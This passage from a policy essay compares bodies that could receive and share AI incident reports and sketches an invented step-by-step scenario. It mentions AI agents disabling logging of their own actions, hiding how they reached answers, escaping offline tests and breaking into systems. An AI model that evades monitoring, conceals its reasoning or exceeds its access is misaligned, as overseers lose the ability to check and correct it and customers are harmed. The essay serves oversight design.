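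| US agencies | US taxpayers | The White House | Companies that decline to report and, in practice, Chinese developers |
| Network of government AI institutes | Participating governments | Each government, for its own institute | Chinese developers, and companies that do not cooperate with an institute |
| OECD | Member governments | Its member governments | Companies that choose not to report; China is not a member |
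| Assessors inside companies | Terms vary; METR took no payment for its OpenAI investigation | The host company, through redactions and delays | Companies that have not invited them |

**The EU's AI Office** has the strongest legal position. It can demand documents and fine companies, and the AI Act applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. Its power to fine is also its main weakness for receiving early warnings. Like the pilots who were reluctant to confess mistakes to their regulator, a developer may prefer to tell someone else about an event that might turn out to be nothing. The AI Office could address this by having a separate team receive reports of near misses and limiting what that team may pass to the staff who enforce the Act.

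In the United States, NIST does not regulate AI developers, so it could collect incident reports as NASA does in aviation. But one of its partners in the voluntary practices on control incidents is the National Security Agency, an intelligence service. A Chinese company is therefore very unlikely to send NIST a description of a weakness in its models, and European developers might hesitate too.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, under the White House accord of September 2026, each company would hire an outside auditor and set up a committee of its own board to evaluate the findings. The findings could go no further than that committee, so the accord leaves open who would warn other developers.

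The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that test AI models. Unlike most ministries, these institutes have staff who can read a transcript and try to reproduce a failure. Each institute could act like a national focal point under the IHR, receiving warnings from abroad and passing them to developers in its own country. So far, governments have given the network a narrower role. The Paris declaration of November 2026 mentions the network's work on making evaluations comparable, and few member institutes could force a developer to answer a question.

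The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is better suited to agreeing on definitions than to responding to an urgent report. Its head said in February 2026 that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, which began with the G7, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Those reports describe how organisations manage risk in general. A competitor could learn from them, but not quickly enough to stop a test on the day of an incident.

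Assessors who work inside a company can see more than any of these bodies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. These terms suit a careful public report better than an urgent warning, since an assessor who finds a dangerous failure may have to negotiate before telling anyone else.

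The assessors would be most useful for checking claims. If a developer told the receiving body that only one agent had misbehaved, the body could ask an assessor already on site to look at the records. The company would have to agree to this in advance, and someone other than the company should pay for it. A fixed annual levy on all frontier developers would work, as long as no company could withhold its share after an unwelcome finding.

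### What governments have proposed

Countries without frontier developers have a particular interest in shared reports. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026), Singapore's digital minister pointed out that governments may depend on AI systems they cannot fully inspect, and have little insight into them when something goes wrong. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) says that countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed meeting in Singapore in October to report faster when AI systems carry out cyberattacks and breaches.

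On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot that would collect reports from governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) explains that participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it. The pilot would include near misses that existing laws do not cover. The hospital in the earlier example could report its agent's failed sign-in even if the developer did not.

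User reports could matter as much for AI as doctors' and journalists' reports do for WHO. But someone would still have to ask the developer whether the same thing had happened to other customers. Wong's pilot would be voluntary and would respect commercial secrets, which may make it hard to insist on an answer. *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised expert talks on AI safety but set no timetable and did not say that countries had accepted the pilot. Earlier that month, Wong had called for something much stronger, an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

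The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to covering warnings between developers. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) supports rapid alerts and the sharing of information, including between AI companies, on serious cyber and control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so OpenAI could have signed in May and still issued no warning in June without clearly violating the text.

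The list of signatories is also incomplete. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), which counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine of each. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes that the declaration remains open. Later signatures may explain the extra countries, but not why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. Hugging Face did sign, so a network built on the declaration could at least include a company that the Forum's agreement leaves out.

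Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory of the September declaration that led to Wong's proposal. The version from the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

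Both countries belong to the United Nations. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to evaluate and verify their risks, drawing on the UN's existing scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A year is very ambitious, given that WHO's members have already missed a deadline for their pathogen annex, even with an existing organisation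 and decades of shared practice to build on.

### A channel between the United States and China

Chinese developers are connected to the rest of the industry. When Hugging Face tried to use American AI models to stop the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and Digi.no reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 solved the problem. Its developer, Z.ai, has told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps a 24-hour duty roster for AI emergencies and has contacts in government agencies, so it could receive an urgent warning if anyone were willing to send one. Chinese rules already require AI services to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities, though these reports mainly help China control information.

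*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* suggests that the U.S. and Chinese governments exchange reports through existing secure contact points within 48 hours of an incident. Each report would describe the model, the kind of failure, the damage, whether the incident had been contained and the next steps. The governments would report incidents that involve death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure that lasts over an hour. The scheme would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, because the two governments do not trust each other enough for anything stricter.

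The best argument for this channel is that it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital during a test, officials in Washington might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state. Even a report that came after the harm would then be valuable. The channel would do less to warn other developers, because it requires a report only after harm has occurred. Its 48-hour deadline also starts with the incident, which a developer may not notice in time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

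The proposal would also have developers from both countries review the reports together. Each government would probably worry about what the other country's engineers might learn. As a more realistic first step, each government could receive a short warning and pass it to its own developers without revealing which foreign company had reported the failure.

### How to warn others without spreading the method

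The receiving body has to tell developers what to look for without giving attackers instructions, which is often possible. For example, the warning "Check whether agents in your offline tests can reach the internet through shared services" is enough for developers to start a search, but it doesn't explain how any agent got out.

The receiving body can also release information in stages. The supplier of a faulty product needs the technical details at once to repair the fault. Other developers need to know the behaviour, how serious it is and what to check. The public can usually wait for the details until the repair is ready, though people whose systems or data are at risk should hear directly and much sooner.

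A common severity scale would help the receiving body warn other developers. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. A warning could give these ratings without describing the jailbreak itself. The scale does not cover agents that misbehave without an attacker, so the receiving body would need a similar scale for them.

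Removing too much detail would make the warning useless. Names, exact dates and customers' data can usually be left out, but the behaviour and its suspected cause should stay. For example, a warning should include METR's finding that OpenAI's agents were trying to hide how they had got their answers.

Developers can then check their own models with a shared test. If the test is harmless, each developer can run it privately and report only the number of attempts and failures. If the test contains a jailbreak that works on many models, the receiving body could keep it on its own computers and let developers connect their models to it. This protects the test but exposes the model, so a company may refuse to connect one it has not released. An assessor already working inside the company could run the test there instead, using a copy its staff cannot see.

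### An invented report, step by step

Suppose six developers belong to a scheme whose receiving body has the powers described above. Developer A uses an agent to speed up its software work. The agent switches off logging of its own actions for 40 minutes, and an engineer notices on Monday morning.

| Time | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:10 | The engineer finds the gap in the agent's records. | Only the engineer's team knows. |
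| Monday, 15:30 | A stops the agent and sends a short notice. | The receiving body learns A's name, the model, what the engineer saw and that A cannot yet explain it. |
| Monday, 17:00 to 20:00 | The duty officer asks whether other teams have seen gaps and who made the recording tool. | The body learns that another team saw a five-minute gap two weeks ago, and that other developers use the same tool. |
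| Tuesday, 09:00 | An analyst finds an old notice in which Developer C blamed missing records on a faulty disk. | Only the body knows about both cases. |
| Tuesday, 10:00 to 14:00 | A reads a draft warning and asks for a week's delay. The body refuses, but removes the agent's task because it could identify A. | A sees the draft, but nothing about C. |
| Tuesday, 14:30 | The body warns the other five developers and the main testing companies. It writes separately to the tool's supplier. | Developers and testers learn the behaviour, its severity and what to check. Only the supplier gets the technical details. |
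| Friday, 14:30 | Four of the five developers have replied. One has found two more gaps. | The body sees each reply. Developers see only the totals. |
| The following Thursday | The supplier has repaired the tool, and the body sends out a test. | Developers get a mock workplace where an agent could switch off its recording. They return only their results. |
| Six weeks later | The body publishes a summary. | The public learns what happened and how many companies found the problem, but not their names. |

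The other developers hear about the problem 29 hours and 20 minutes after the engineer noticed it. The longest wait is the 13 hours overnight between the duty officer's questions and the analyst's search, so in a more urgent case the body could warn the other developers on Monday evening and send the details later.

A voluntary club would be most likely to fail on Tuesday morning, because A has a commercial reason to delay. The body can refuse the delay only because A accepted that rule when it joined. C's earlier notice gives the body grounds to refuse, since it shows that a second developer has seen what may be the same failure. If C had never reported its missing records, A's failure would have looked like an isolated case.

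The body also has to deal with any developer that does not reply to a warning. It could call the company, ask an assessor there to check, and finally tell a regulator that the company had ignored the warning. Without some consequence for not replying, a developer could treat warnings as optional.

If the gaps turn out to be a harmless bug, the developers will have lost a few hours, and the body should send a correction promptly so that they take the next warning seriously. If the agent had used those 40 minutes to enter a customer's system, A would have to tell the customer on Monday, without waiting for the body to write to anyone. The body should ask A for proof that it had told the customer, and contact the customer directly if A had none.
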